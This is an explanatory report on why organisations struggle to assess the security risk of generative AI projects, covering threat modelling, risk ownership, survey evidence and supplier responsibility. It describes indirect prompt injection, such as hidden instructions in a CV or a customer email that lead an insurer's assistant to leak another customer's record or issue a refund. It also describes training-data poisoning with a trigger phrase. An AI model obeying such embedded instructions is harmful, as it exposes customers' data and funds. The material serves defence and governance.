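# Organisational obstacles to security risk assessment of generative AI projects

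## What is a security risk assessment, and what does generative AI change?

In a security risk assessment, an organisation identifies what attackers could target in a system, judges how likely and how harmful each attack would be, and decides what to do about it. Organisations have assessed ordinary software this way for decades, and many now have to do the same for generative AI projects. These projects build or deploy a product or internal tool that relies on a generative model. Examples include a chatbot that answers customers' questions about their orders and an internal assistant that summarises contracts for a legal department. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and produces its output by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word).

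The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for federal agencies, describes risk as typically a function of the harm an event would cause and the likelihood that it happens. Assessors estimate both for every threat they can think of and rank the results so that decision makers can focus on the most important risks. This leaves a lot of room for judgement. NIST does not prescribe a format or level of rigour, and it cautions that the results depend on the quality of the data and the skill of the assessors.

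### The steps of an ordinary assessment

The UK Government Cyber Unit's *Secure by Design Example Threat Model*, last updated in March 2026, illustrates the steps with a fictional department that gives grants to small companies and sole traders. The department wants a web service where applicants submit and track proposals, reviewers evaluate them and staff pay out the money. The service's design includes no language model, so the example shows the ordinary case.

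The assessors begin by describing what the system is for, who uses it and what needs protecting. The things that need protecting are called assets, and they can be data, such as the applicants' bank details, or something intangible, such as public trust in the service. The team also sets the scope of the assessment. According to the Government Security Group's *Performing a security risk assessment*, guidance for teams building British government services, the scope usually ends where the team's influence over the safeguards ends. Under the same guidance, teams agree in advance how long the results will stay accurate enough to base decisions on.

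Next the team draws a data flow diagram, which shows the system's processes, data stores, outside parties and the data that moves between them. In the grant service, an applicant is an outside party, the web application is a process, the database of applications is a data store, and a document the applicant sends to the web application is a data flow. The team then marks the trust boundaries on the diagram, which are the points where data or requests pass from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one. An applicant's document crosses a trust boundary when it passes from the public internet into the department's application. *Evaluate application threats with threat modeling*, Microsoft training material for software designers, states that the system must check who sent each flow across a boundary, whether that sender has permission, and whether the content is valid.

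The participants go through the diagram piece by piece and ask what an attacker could do at each point. Many use STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist named after the initials of its six threat types. The Government Cyber Unit listed 14 threats to the grant service, with each type appearing at least twice.

| Threat type | Meaning | Example from the grant service | Threats of this type |
|---|---|---|---|
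| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | An attacker logs in with a password that a user also had on another site | 2 |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | An attacker redirects a grant to a different bank account | 2 |
| Repudiation | Denying an action afterwards | An official denies having authorised a grant | 2 |
| Information disclosure | Leaking data to people who should not see it | An attacker steals sensitive records from the database | 3 |
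| Denial of service | Making the system unavailable | A flood of traffic overwhelms the website | 3 |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights one should not have | An applicant acquires an administrator's access | 2 |

The checklist works as a prompt for ideas. In *Threat Modelling*, the UK Government Digital Service tells its teams not to worry about which category an attack belongs in, as long as somebody writes the attack down. Microsoft advises in *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* that STRIDE helps novices, but that people who rely on it alone may miss serious design flaws they would find only by thinking like an attacker. Practitioners call the work up to this point threat modelling, which means working out from a system's design who might attack it, by what route and to what effect.

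The Government Security Group recommends scoring each threat's likelihood from 1 (unlikely) to 5 (almost certain) and its impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (critical), then multiplying the two to rate its severity. A threat that scores 4 on both has a severity of 16 out of 25, which counts as high. In the Group's sample entry for a grant system, a criminal uploads a document containing malicious code. The likelihood is 4 and the impact 3, so the severity is 12, or medium.

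Other organisations calculate risk differently. GDS teams rate from 0 to 5 how much the attacker stands to gain and how difficult the attack would be, then subtract the difficulty from the gain. This formula leaves out harm to the organisation, so the two methods can rank the same threats differently. Both rely on people's estimates. The Government Security Group acknowledges that risk assessment is not an exact science and that two people may interpret the same results differently, and it wants teams to be clear about who has the final say when advice conflicts.

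After rating the threats, the team decides how to respond to each one. The UK government's *Responding to and mitigating security risks* lists four responses. A team can treat a risk by adding safeguards, tolerate it, terminate it by changing or dropping the feature that causes it, or transfer it to another party by contract. Transfer moves the liability without reducing the risk, so the guidance describes it as often unsuitable. The obvious response to the malicious upload is to treat the risk by scanning every file for malware.

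Safeguards take time to build and can make a service worse. In their grant example, officials estimated that requiring two people to approve certain actions would take several months to build and would make the service more tiresome to use. Stopping applicants from changing their own bank details online would take only several days, but staff would then have to make the changes by hand, with delays and mistakes.

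No set of safeguards removes every risk, so someone has to accept the remaining, or residual, risk on the organisation's behalf. This risk owner has the authority to accept, reduce or refuse a risk and answers for the result. On British government projects, the risk owner is the senior responsible owner, the official in charge. According to the UK government's *Risk assessment workshop*, that official should be the last to sign off the security documents and need not have any security qualification. In the US Department of Defense, the risk owner is an "authorizing official", a senior executive who formally takes responsibility for running a system at an acceptable level of risk, according to the DoD Cyber Exchange's *Risk Management* pages.

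The team records this in a risk register, which lists each risk with its score, safeguards and responsible people. Even a well-kept register can name two responsible people for one risk. In the Government Security Group's entry for the malicious upload, the senior responsible owner is "accountable" and another official, the information asset owner, is the "risk owner".

### Who takes part, and when

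An assessment needs knowledge that no single department has. The developers know how the system works, including its undocumented parts. The product manager, who decides what the product should do, knows what a feature is worth to the business and what a delay would cost. The security team knows how attackers operate and usually leads the assessment. Legal and privacy staff judge what the law requires, especially when the system handles personal data. Executives decide at the end whether to accept the residual risk.

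Microsoft advises bringing engineers, product owners, security analysts and testers together for a meeting of at least two hours. The team usually spends the first hour reaching a shared understanding of the architecture, so it starts looking for threats only in the second. If the system is too big for one meeting, Microsoft suggests splitting it up and modelling the parts separately.

The Government Security Group's *Performing threat modelling* places threat modelling in the design and build phase, before risks are scored, because changing a design costs much less than repairing a finished product. Security staff commonly review the system shortly before release and approve it, send it back or refuse it. In US federal agencies, the equivalent decision is a formal authorisation to operate, which NIST lists among the decisions a risk assessment can support.

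Teams are supposed to keep assessing risk after a project is approved. The Government Security Group wants them to repeat the threat modelling whenever a design change has security implications or somebody identifies a new threat. GDS recommends that teams review their list of threats every two months and consider rerunning the full sessions every year or before a significant architecture change.

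### What a generative AI project adds

A generative AI project goes through the same steps, but the diagram has some unfamiliar parts. The model is at the centre. Many organisations use a supplier's model instead of training their own. They send it text through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another, and the supplier's computers send text back.

The development team builds the rest of the application around that exchange. When a user asks a question, the application sends the model a single text containing the developer's instructions (for example, to answer only questions about the company's products), the user's question, passages retrieved from a collection of documents, and often notes stored during earlier conversations, which developers call memory. If the model replies with a request to use a tool, such as looking up an order or sending an email,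 the application runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. A system in which the model chooses and carries out actions in this way is called an agent.

*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a real system at a small or medium-sized company that takes in customers' emails with PDF attachments and produces market reports tailored to each customer. Its data flow diagram has ten processes, seven data stores, 27 data flows and two outside parties. Only three of the ten processes use an LLM, which the company calls through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI cloud service rather than developing its own. Most of the system is therefore ordinary software, and everything in an ordinary security risk assessment still applies to it. The LLM adds a component that acts on text, including text that comes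 from strangers.

In a February 2026 account of how it is adapting its secure development process to AI, Microsoft lists prompts, plugins, retrieved data, model updates, memory and external APIs as points where unsafe input can enter. The development team does not control all of these. For example, a supplier can update a model after the review, even if the team has not changed its code.

Prompt injection is text that gets a language model to follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives inside a document, email or web page that the model reads. For example, a job applicant might hide an instruction in their CV telling the model to approve them for interview.

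The CV example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A malware scanner like the one protecting the grant service would pass that CV, because the file contains a sentence rather than malicious code. David C advises risk owners to treat prompt injection as a residual risk that no product will fully remove, since a model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. This makes the last step of the assessment, accepting the remaining risk, more important. The person who signs off an ordinary project may be accepting a few leftover risks, but with an LLM they are accepting a known, unsolved weakness and have to judge whether the system can tolerate it.

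Generative AI also changes the risk rating. David C defines the worst case as whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the tools that the model can call. A weakness in an assistant that only drafts replies for staff to read would score low on impact. The same weakness would score much higher if the team let the assistant send the replies itself, even though the model is unchanged.

### How software teams organise their work

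Changes of that size can happen in a fortnight. Many teams follow an agile method such as Scrum, whose rules Schwaber and Sutherland set out in *The Scrum Guide* (2020). A Scrum team works in back-to-back sprints, which are fixed periods of a month or less, often two weeks, and completes a small set of changes in each. The work comes from the backlog, an ordered list of everything the product needs, so a safeguard has to compete with every new feature for a place on it. One person, the product owner, is accountable for the order. At the start of a sprint, the developers pick the items they expect to finish. They may release finished work before the sprint ends, and Schwaber and Sutherland insist that the closing meeting, where the team shows its results, should never serve as a gate to release. A team on two-week sprints will complete about four of them in the two months that GDS recommends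 between reviews.

Organisations face three obstacles when assessing the security risk of generative AI projects. First, it is often unclear who owns the risk. The product owner orders the work, the security team scores the threats, an executive signs off and a supplier runs the model, so each can assume that the risk belongs to somebody else. Second, reviews designed for ordinary software overlook attacks on the model. Microsoft acknowledges that traditional threat models do not account for prompt injection, poisoned data or malicious tools. Third, assessments fail to keep pace with development. NIST warned in 2012 that any risk assessment is valid only for a limited time because systems and threats change, and Microsoft now finds that new models, tools and agent behaviour arrive faster than traditional reviews can handle.

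## Who in an organisation owns the security risk of its AI projects?

Often nobody owns the security risk of an AI project, even when every decision about the project has an owner. Job titles and risk registers are weak evidence of ownership, because an organisation can name someone as risk owner without giving them any power over the system. A more useful approach is to work out what someone needs to accept, reduce or refuse a risk, and then check whether anybody has it.

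### What ownership requires

A risk owner needs the authority to stop a release, remove a feature or switch the system off. Someone who can only write a critical report is an adviser. The owner also needs a budget, or the power to make another department spend its own. In the grant service example, an owner who could not pay for the months of work on two-person approval could only have tolerated the risk or dropped the feature.

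The owner of an LLM project's security risk also has to know which untrusted text reaches the model, what the model's tools can do, and that prompt injection has no complete fix. Lastly, the owner has to answer for the outcome, for example by explaining a leak of customers' data to the board or the regulator. People who will never have to give that explanation face few consequences for accepting risks, so they will probably accept too many.

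*The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (Frimpong, 2026), a theoretical paper, distinguishes governance formalisation from governance control. Formalisation means the committees, policies and job titles that an organisation can point to. Control means its actual ability to decide how an AI system behaves, whether it goes live and how it changes. An organisation can add a great deal of formalisation without gaining any control.

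### An illustration: an assistant that reads customer email

In an invented example, an insurer builds an assistant that reads customers' emails, looks up their policies and answers routine questions. Six decisions determine how dangerous the assistant is, and each has a clear owner.

| Decision | Who makes it | What that person weighs |
|---|---|---|
| Which model to use | Head of IT platforms | Price, quality, the supplier's contract |
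| Which data the assistant can read | Customer records manager | Whether the assistant needs the data to do its job |
| Which tools it can use | Lead engineer | What makes the assistant work well |
| When to release it | Product owner, after a security review | Whether the feature is ready and worth having |
| How to monitor it | Security operations team | Signs of attack in the logs |
| Whether to shut it down | Head of customer service | Whether staff could cope without it |

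An attacker could send the insurer an email containing a hidden instruction for the assistant to look up another policyholder and put that person's details in its reply. This works only if the model follows the instruction, the assistant can access other customers' records, and it can send a reply that no employee has read.

Each decision looked reasonable at the time. The head of IT platforms chose a model with a weakness that competing models share. The records manager gave the assistant access to the whole database because customers sometimes write from unfamiliar addresses, on the understanding that staff would check every reply. Some weeks later, the lead engineer let the assistant send routine replies unreviewed, since staff were approving nearly all of them without reading them. The product owner released that change as a small improvement. The security operations team sees an ordinary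 email leaving the company's own account.

Nobody in the table can accept the combined risk. The product owner can delay a release but cannot cut off the assistant's access to customer records or make customer service pay people to read the replies. The head of customer service can switch the assistant off, but has never heard of prompt injection and believes that the security review dealt with any serious risks. The security staff understand the attack but can only advise. The most junior person with authority over all six decisions is the chief operating officer, several levels up, who may not know that the assistant can send email.

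The insurer could close this gap by putting one person in charge of the whole assistant, but that person would need a veto over decisions made in other departments. If the head of customer service had the role, for instance, they could refuse a model that IT had chosen for the entire company. Departments do not give up that control easily, which is one reason the gap tends to remain.

### Who leads, according to the surveys

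Two surveys from the summer of 2025 produced very different answers. In August and September, Acuvity (2025), a company that sold AI security software, surveyed about 275 security and technology leaders at US companies with more than 500 employees. Proofpoint, another security vendor, now publishes the results as *The State of AI Security 2025* (2025). Respondents could choose one answer when asked who has "primary responsibility for AI security in your organization?"

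The chief information officer (CIO), who runs IT, was the most common choice, at 29%. The chief data officer followed at 17.4%, then the infrastructure and operations team at 15%. The chief information security officer (CISO), the executive in charge of security, came fourth at 14.5%. Another 12.3% named the chief technology officer or the engineering department, and 10.1% said several functions shared the responsibility.

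When Proofpoint asked who was responsible for AI security, 29% of respondents named the CIO. Its report misstates this as CIOs controlling 29% of AI security decisions, which the survey did not count. The report also mislabels a question about likely incidents as "select one only", although the answers add up to about 300%. The same label on the responsibility question is probably right, because those answers add up to 98%.

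The other survey comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes good security practice in cloud computing and AI. It collected 300 online responses from IT and security professionals. Google paid for the work and helped to write the questionnaire. According to *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025), security teams take the lead in protecting AI in 53% of organisations.

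The two surveys put the share of organisations where security leads at 53% and 14.5%. They ran within a few months of each other, so a real change in practice is unlikely to explain the gap. The main reason is probably that the questions differ. One was about protecting AI systems, which means work such as running safeguards and watching for attacks. The other was about primary responsibility, which is closer to accountability, and a CIO can hold it while the security team does the work.

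Help Net Security's *Governance maturity defines enterprise AI confidence* describes a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which answers about ownership also varied with the question. Respondents said that dedicated AI teams, IT departments and cross-functional groups all had a part in deploying AI, but more than half said security teams were the primary owners of protection. CISOs often oversaw the AI security budget alongside technology and business leaders. A single figure from this survey for who owns AI security therefore covers only deployment, protection or funding.

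The choice of respondents and answers can also affect the results. Acuvity surveyed CIOs, CISOs and chief data officers, some of whom may have named their own office. Three of the survey's answers (the CIO, infrastructure, and the chief technology officer) describe technology departments, and together they drew 56%. The published answers don't include "nobody", the answer the insurer in the example should have given.

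Another reason for caution is that Acuvity, Proofpoint and Google all sell security products, and a finding that ownership is confused helps to sell them. This commercial interest cannot explain much of the difference between the two surveys, though, because the sponsors of both shared it.

### Do the people in charge have what they need?

A survey can show that someone leads without showing that they could refuse a risk. *Where Are the AI Governance Roles?* (2026) provides the best evidence on authority. It mapped formal AI governance jobs, including those in ethics and legal compliance as well as security, in 351 organisations across six regions. In 285 organisations, a senior manager described how much power the highest AI governance role had.

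| Power of the highest AI governance role | Organisations | Share of the 285 |
|---|---|---|
| Can approve or veto AI systems | 58 | 20% |
| Advisory but influential | 113 | 40% |
| Documentation and compliance only | 56 | 20% |
| Symbolic | 39 | 14% |
| Respondent not sure | 19 | 7% |

Only a fifth of these roles would pass the test of authority. When the researchers asked whom the role reported to, the most common answer was "not sure", given by 79 of 282 respondents, even though the study admitted only people with a thorough knowledge of their organisation's governance.

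The sample is not representative, and organisations with formal roles are probably more common in it than in the wider economy. The researchers found organisations partly by searching for phrases such as "responsible AI lead" and "AI governance committee", then encouraged recipients to pass the questionnaire on.

The most direct evidence on budgets comes from an April and May 2026 survey of 113 CISOs by IANS, which sells research and advice to security leaders, and Artico Search, which recruits them. *CISOs say AI risk falls with stronger security programmes* (Lagonsin, 2026) compares CISOs who were optimistic about managing AI risk over the next 24 months with those who were pessimistic. Among the optimists, 81% controlled the AI security budget, compared with 50% of the pessimists. Similarly, 74% of the optimists said that their company had clearly defined who owned AI governance, compared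 with 40% of the pessimists.

Clear ownership and a budget go with confidence, but the survey cannot establish that they cause it, because a well-run company may have all three. Splitting 113 people into groups also leaves few in each, and optimism measures how people feel about the future, not how many incidents they have. Half of the pessimists had the budget for safeguards and fewer than half had clear ownership, so paying for safeguards and owning the risk are separate matters in practice.

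Steve Martano, a partner at Artico, argues that most data on AI risk comes from vendors and reflects their interests, whereas this survey records the views of the executives who advise companies on AI risk. His point is fair, but IANS and Artico make their money from CISOs, and a finding that companies should give CISOs clearer authority and bigger budgets suits their customers.

People at the top have the most trouble getting information about AI risk. Heimdal (2026), a security vendor, surveyed 1,000 IT professionals through the polling platform Pollfish in the first week of May 2026, half in the US and half in the UK. In the US, 29% of top executives and vice presidents said their organisation had AI risk under control, compared with 7% of the mid-level practitioners who manage it. The gap was smaller in the UK, at 18% compared with 11%. Heimdal describes both gaps as statistically significant.

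The survey did not establish whether the executives or the practitioners were right. Practitioners may see daily failures that never reach executives, or they may know only their own part of the organisation and miss safeguards elsewhere. Another result supports the practitioners. Among UK teams with a full view of how their organisation used AI, 56% named data leakage as a top concern, against 27% of teams with no view. If knowing more makes people more worried, an executive who accepts a residual risk without close knowledge of the project is likely to underestimate it.

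Senior people also disagree about whether responsibility for generative AI is clear. NTT DATA (2025), an IT services company, published a survey by the agency Jigsaw Research of more than 2,300 senior decision-makers on generative AI in 34 countries. It found that 54% of CISOs considered internal guidelines or policies on responsibility for generative AI unclear, while only 20% of chief executives agreed.

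The phrase "GenAI responsibility" in NTT DATA's summary could mean who is responsible or how to use the technology responsibly, so the figure is weaker evidence on ownership than it first appears. But 97% of the same CISOs considered themselves decision-makers on generative AI, so many of them evidently take part in decisions without a clear account of what they are meant to decide. A chief executive may well find the arrangements clear because they approved them and do not have to apply them to an assistant that reads email.

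### Four candidates

The CISO is the obvious owner of a security risk. IANS's *The CISO's Expanding AI Mandate* (2026) argues for giving CISOs this role because they understand the technology, have experience of managing risk and already work with the legal, compliance and data departments. More than 85% of the CISOs IANS polled were already writing AI policies or updating their existing security frameworks to cover AI.

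IANS concedes that much of AI governance, including bias, regulation and transparency, lies outside traditional security. That matters less if the CISO owns only the security risk. The CISO's lack of power is a bigger problem. According to IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026), companies adopted generative AI so quickly that security teams became responsible for decisions they had not made. At the insurer, the CISO would answer for a leak that resulted from the lead engineer's choice of permissions.

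Making the CISO the risk owner also biases decisions towards refusing projects, because a CISO is blamed for an incident but gets little credit for a useful assistant. Once the CISO owns the risk, the security team no longer has the independence to challenge whoever accepts it. Many organisations have no CISO in any case. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Deloitte, a consultancy that advises on cyber risk, surveyed 662 senior technology leaders at organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. Only 49% reported having a CISO, up from 31% in 2023.

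Deloitte prefers to give each significant use of AI a business owner and have the CISO coordinate. The argument for business ownership is that the business unit knows what the system is worth, can change or drop it, and suffers when customers leave. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe (2026)*, a guide for organisations outside the EU that the law may affect, similarly recommends a named business owner for every important AI system, with a documented route for oversight by legal, compliance, technology and security staff.

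The weakness of this arrangement is that the business unit wants the product. Its managers have targets to meet and may not understand how a sentence in an email can be an attack. They can ask the security team, but a launch date gives them reasons not to ask too many questions. Deloitte found that only 11% of technology leaders considered legal, compliance and risk functions critical to their objectives. Business managers under the same pressure may well feel similarly.

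Deloitte proposes a map of decision rights, which records who can approve a system, who can pause or restrict it, whom to consult and whom to inform. The organisation also decides in advance which of the system's actions need a person's approval and which events trigger a pause. At the insurer, the head of customer service might have the right to approve the assistant, while the security operations team could suspend its access to email at any hour without asking permission. The lead engineer would have had to go back to the owner before letting the assistant send its own replies.

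Deloitte's proposal could recreate the original problem because it gives each use of AI a business owner, a technical owner and a risk oversight owner. This works only if one of them can make the final decision, and Deloitte says that a single accountable owner can make clear who is responsible for the outcome. It also suggests measuring how long it takes to revoke an agent's access, which is a good check on whether people actually have the authority the map gives them.

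The third possible owner is a chief AI officer. This executive sees all of an organisation's AI projects, not just those of one business unit, and could notice that five departments had connected the same model to customer records. *Strategic Integration of Artificial Intelligence in the C-Suite* (2024) argues that AI raises the question of who has authority over a machine's judgements, which older ways of governing IT did not cover. Somebody has to settle what a model should optimise for, which decisions it may make and when a person must step in.

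When companies announce the appointment of an AI executive, they emphasise governance and risk less than any of the role's four other functions, according to *Strategic Integration of Artificial Intelligence in the C-Suite*, even though the paper treats accountability as central to the job. An executive whose main task is to spread AI through the company has the same conflict of interest as a business unit, on a larger scale. AI executives are also still rare. In *Where Are the AI Governance Roles?*, the highest AI governance role was at the top executive level in only 22 of 284 organisations, including those where a CIO or chief technology officer had an explicit AI remit.

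Committees are much more common. According to IANS, half of organisations have one dedicated to AI governance. These committees bring together the departments whose knowledge an assessment needs. At the insurer, customer service, IT, security and legal staff might well have spotted the combination of permissions if they had met.

Frimpong argues that oversight bodies can weaken control. Each new layer divides authority further, and a committee without a veto can discuss a system but not stop it. In his example of an AI lending system, authority is scattered among technology teams who run the infrastructure, compliance staff who interpret the rules, lawyers who handle liability, data staff who look after the datasets and operational managers who act on the results. Frimpong has no data to test this hypothesis, but the Cloud Security Alliance provides some support. It observes that AI governance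 often goes to a committee instead of a person. Of the 284 organisations that described their highest AI governance role, 43 named a committee without a formal leader.

The business unit has the best claim to own the risk of a single system, because it is the only candidate that can normally drop the feature and also bears the loss if things go wrong. The security team should be able to pause the system on its own authority, and the business owner should sign a plain statement of the unsolved weakness so that nobody later assumes the review fixed it. Committees are better suited to setting rules across projects and settling disputes between departments. This is a judgement based on incentives and powers, because none of these surveys compared incident numbers under different owners.

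### What the model developers publish

Companies that develop AI models also have difficulties with ownership. After the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, twelve of them published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

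The median score for risk governance was 20%, ranging from 7% for Cohere to 49% for Anthropic. A company that matched the best of its peers on every governance criterion would have scored 75%. The scoring involved judgement and measured the companies' written commitments, so some may have risk owners they do not mention. The frameworks also contain little about everyday products, so a low score does not show how well a company would handle an email assistant.

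Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for their rules on whether to go ahead with a model, but seven scored 10% or less for naming the people who own the risks. Microsoft scored highest on ownership, with 75%, because it delegates risk management to designated senior executives.

Only G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, had a dedicated management committee for these risks, with four named posts, including the head of technology risk and the general counsel. OpenAI had a strong advisory group, but the company's leadership could make decisions without the group's participation, and the board could reverse those decisions. Anthropic had an officer whose duties included approving decisions to train or deploy models, but Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer was meant to make those decisions or challenge the people who did.

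## Who answers for the risk when the model comes from a supplier?

When an organisation builds on a supplier's model, the supplier makes some of the decisions that determine how dangerous the finished system is. Even an executive with authority over every department involved cannot veto those decisions. But the organisation usually controls the parts of the system that determine how much harm an attack can do.

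### Who controls what

At the insurer with the email assistant, control would divide as follows if the company reached the model through a supplier's API.

| Part of the system | Who controls it | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and training | Supplier | Whether malicious text has shaped the model's behaviour |
| Model updates | Supplier | Whether the model in use is the one the team tested |
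| Built-in safeguards | Supplier | How often the model obeys instructions hidden in an email |
| Developer's instructions | Insurer | What the assistant tries to do with each email |
| Connected data | Insurer | Whose records an attacker could reach |
| Tools | Insurer | What an attacker could make the assistant do |
| Users | Insurer | Who can send the assistant text |

The division of responsibility between a company and its supplier depends on the type of purchase. A company that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers decides when to update it, but had no say in its training. A company that buys a finished assistant leaves the supplier to write most of the instructions and build most of the tools.

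The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) proposes that model developers should do the work for which they have much better information or capability than anyone else, such as tests that need direct access to the training data. Companies further down the supply chain would use the information the developer gives them, ask for more when they need it and report serious vulnerabilities back.

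The model's developer cannot assess every risk, because it does not know what its customers will build. As *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out, some risks arise only when a company connects a model to particular tools in a particular setting.

### Three failures

An attacker can poison a model by publishing web pages containing text designed to teach it bad behaviour, which the supplier then collects as training data. The model might behave normally until an email contains a certain phrase, then do whatever the sender asks. Only the supplier could have prevented the poisoning, by checking its sources, and even careful checking may fail. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, warns that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if they discover it at all. The insurer could have limited the damage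 by giving the assistant few powers.

Attackers can also tamper with a released model and upload the altered copy to a public site. A company can detect this by comparing the downloaded file's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the file does, with the hash the developer published. This check cannot detect poisoning that happened during training.

The second failure is the leak of a policyholder's record through a hidden instruction in an email. The supplier could have made the model harder to fool, but not immune. The insurer could have stopped this leak with ordinary code that confirms the customer's identity and then gives the model only that customer's record. This would have caused some inconvenience, since staff would have to handle emails from customers the code could not identify. If the record had leaked from the supplier's own computers, where the insurer's emails also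 go, the supplier would have been the one able to prevent it.

Finally, if the insurer adds a tool for paying refunds, an email could lead the assistant to refund a premium that the customer never paid. The supplier's training might make the model refuse, but the insurer has more dependable options, such as having code check the payment history, capping the amount or asking an employee to approve each refund.

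In two of these three cases, the insurer had the more reliable safeguard, so an insurer that waited for its supplier to deal with the risk would be neglecting the safeguards most likely to work. This does not settle who should bear the cost, because a supplier that advertised its model as safe for unsupervised payments would deserve part of the blame.

### Where organisations place the responsibility

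In a survey of senior executives at 1,000 companies in early 2024, 88% placed responsibility for mitigating generative AI risks on the developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024, *Responsible AI in the Global Context*). The survey excluded companies with annual revenue below $499 million.

The figure comes from asking executives whether they agreed with a single statement, that these developers, rather than the organisations using the models, "will be responsible for the mitigation of all associated risks". Some executives may have agreed because they expected regulators to impose that duty, whether or not they thought it fair. The statement also covered every kind of risk, including bias and factual errors, and executives could not choose shared responsibility. In the same survey, 72% said employees and end-users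 would be critical in identifying and mitigating risks, so many executives must have agreed with both statements.

Opinion was much more divided in a newer survey. ABBYY, which sells document-processing software, commissioned Opinium Research to survey 1,200 senior managers in six countries between 15 July and 3 August 2026. Opinium asked managers whose companies used AI who should be responsible when it produces harmful or false outputs.

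| Who should be responsible | Share of managers |
|---|---|
| The organisation and the vendor together | 31% |
| Mainly the organisation using the AI | 26% |
| The AI vendor alone | 20% |
| The end user | 12% |
| Regulators | 10% |

Opinion may have changed in those two years as companies gained experience with the technology. The comparison cannot establish this, because ABBYY's survey included companies with as few as 100 employees and asked about outputs rather than all risks. The difference in the answers offered probably matters more. When managers could choose shared responsibility, it was the most popular answer, and only a fifth held the vendor solely responsible. ABBYY is a vendor, so it has some interest in that result.

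ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, asked more than 3,400 of them who would be ultimately responsible if an AI system caused harm in their organisation. Of these, 28% named the board or executives, 18% the CIO or chief technology officer, and 13% the CISO, while 20% did not know. The published answers do not include the supplier. In effect, respondents were naming who would have to explain the harm, and that person works for the organisation even if the supplier caused it.

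Experts also assign a lot of responsibility to model developers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated how responsible different parties were for 24 risks, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). The median rating for developers of general-purpose models was 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also scored 4 or 5 on most risks. Several parties can score highly for the same risk, so a high rating for developers does not mean that the companies using their models bear no responsibility.

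Practitioners disagree about who is accountable. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose employers had built AI into their core business. Some were certain that the AI provider was accountable, whoever had supplied the data or built the components. Others thought that so many companies contributed to a system that accountability had become unclear. They wondered, for example, who would be responsible if a company bought data to train a model and the data later caused problems. Ten of the 15 wanted clearer lines of responsibility.

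McCormack and colleagues suggest that these views vary with people's jobs. Technical staff, they say, concentrated on weaknesses in the system, while non-technical staff saw accountability as a matter for external providers or the compliance department. Their own table fits this poorly, because two of the three participants who held the provider accountable worked in IT infrastructure or cyber security. The researchers recruited all 15 participants through their professional networks, so the interviews are better evidence that experienced people disagree than of how many hold each view.

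### What a buyer can check

A buyer that accepts its share of the responsibility still has to find out what it is buying. The easiest place to start is the supplier's documentation, which may cover the model's intended uses, known limitations and test results. The supplier decides what to include, so the buyer should not assume that the documentation mentions every problem.

Many suppliers can provide an auditor's report or a certificate, commonly for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. An ISO 27001 certificate gives the buyer some assurance about how the supplier runs its security, such as who can access its computers, but not about how often the model follows instructions in an attacker's email.

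McCormack and colleagues' interviewees raised doubts about the audits themselves. Some described companies discussing the findings with an auditor before the official report existed, and two mentioned financial pressure on auditors to approve. Ten said they had to take other companies' compliance on blind faith. Participants said that even a site visit could not fully establish whether a supplier's governance was trustworthy.

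Contract terms can make up for some of what a buyer cannot see. A buyer can ask the supplier to give notice before changing the model, report security incidents quickly and delete customers' data after a set period. A written list of who does what also helps, because it exposes tasks that each side had left to the other. These terms give the buyer information and a claim for compensation, but they do not stop an attack. A small company that signs up online to a supplier's standard terms probably cannot negotiate them.

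The buyer's own tests are the most useful check, because only the buyer can attack the finished system with the buyer's instructions, records and tools in place. But testing cannot rule out a poisoned model, since the testers would have to guess the phrase that triggers the bad behaviour.

The buyer cannot inspect the training data either. In *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025) tried to trace what went into 3,859 applications on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models and software. Ordinary software libraries were relatively easy to identify because developers list them in a file. Only 2,008 applications named the models they used, and just 308 directly mentioned their datasets. The researchers recovered more from the models' descriptions, but those depended on what users had chosen to write. Hobbyists and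 researchers probably built many of these applications, so the numbers may not hold for commercial products. Customers of a company that keeps its training data secret have even less information.

The EU now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. A buyer can learn from the summary what kinds of sources the supplier used, but could not use it to detect a few planted pages among billions.

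### Updates by the supplier

Even a thorough check applies only to the version of the model that the buyer tested. Suppose the insurer's security team sends the assistant 500 emails containing hidden instructions, and it follows the instructions in five of them. The team rates the likelihood of an attack as low, so the head of customer service accepts the residual risk. Two months later, the supplier puts a new version behind the same API. The new version follows instructions more reliably, including an attacker's, and would follow those in 40 of the same 500 emails.

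Nobody at the insurer has changed any code, and the data flow diagram is still correct, so nothing prompts a new review. The risk register now contains a score for a model the insurer no longer uses. The update could just as easily have made the assistant safer, but the insurer cannot know without repeating the tests.

Some suppliers let customers stay on a fixed version of a model until they choose to move, which gives them time to test the next one. Customers still have to move if the supplier later retires the old version. Going back after a bad update can also be difficult. In ABBYY's survey, only 35% of organisations could roll back an AI system, and the same share could shut one down in an emergency.

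### How the rules divide the duties

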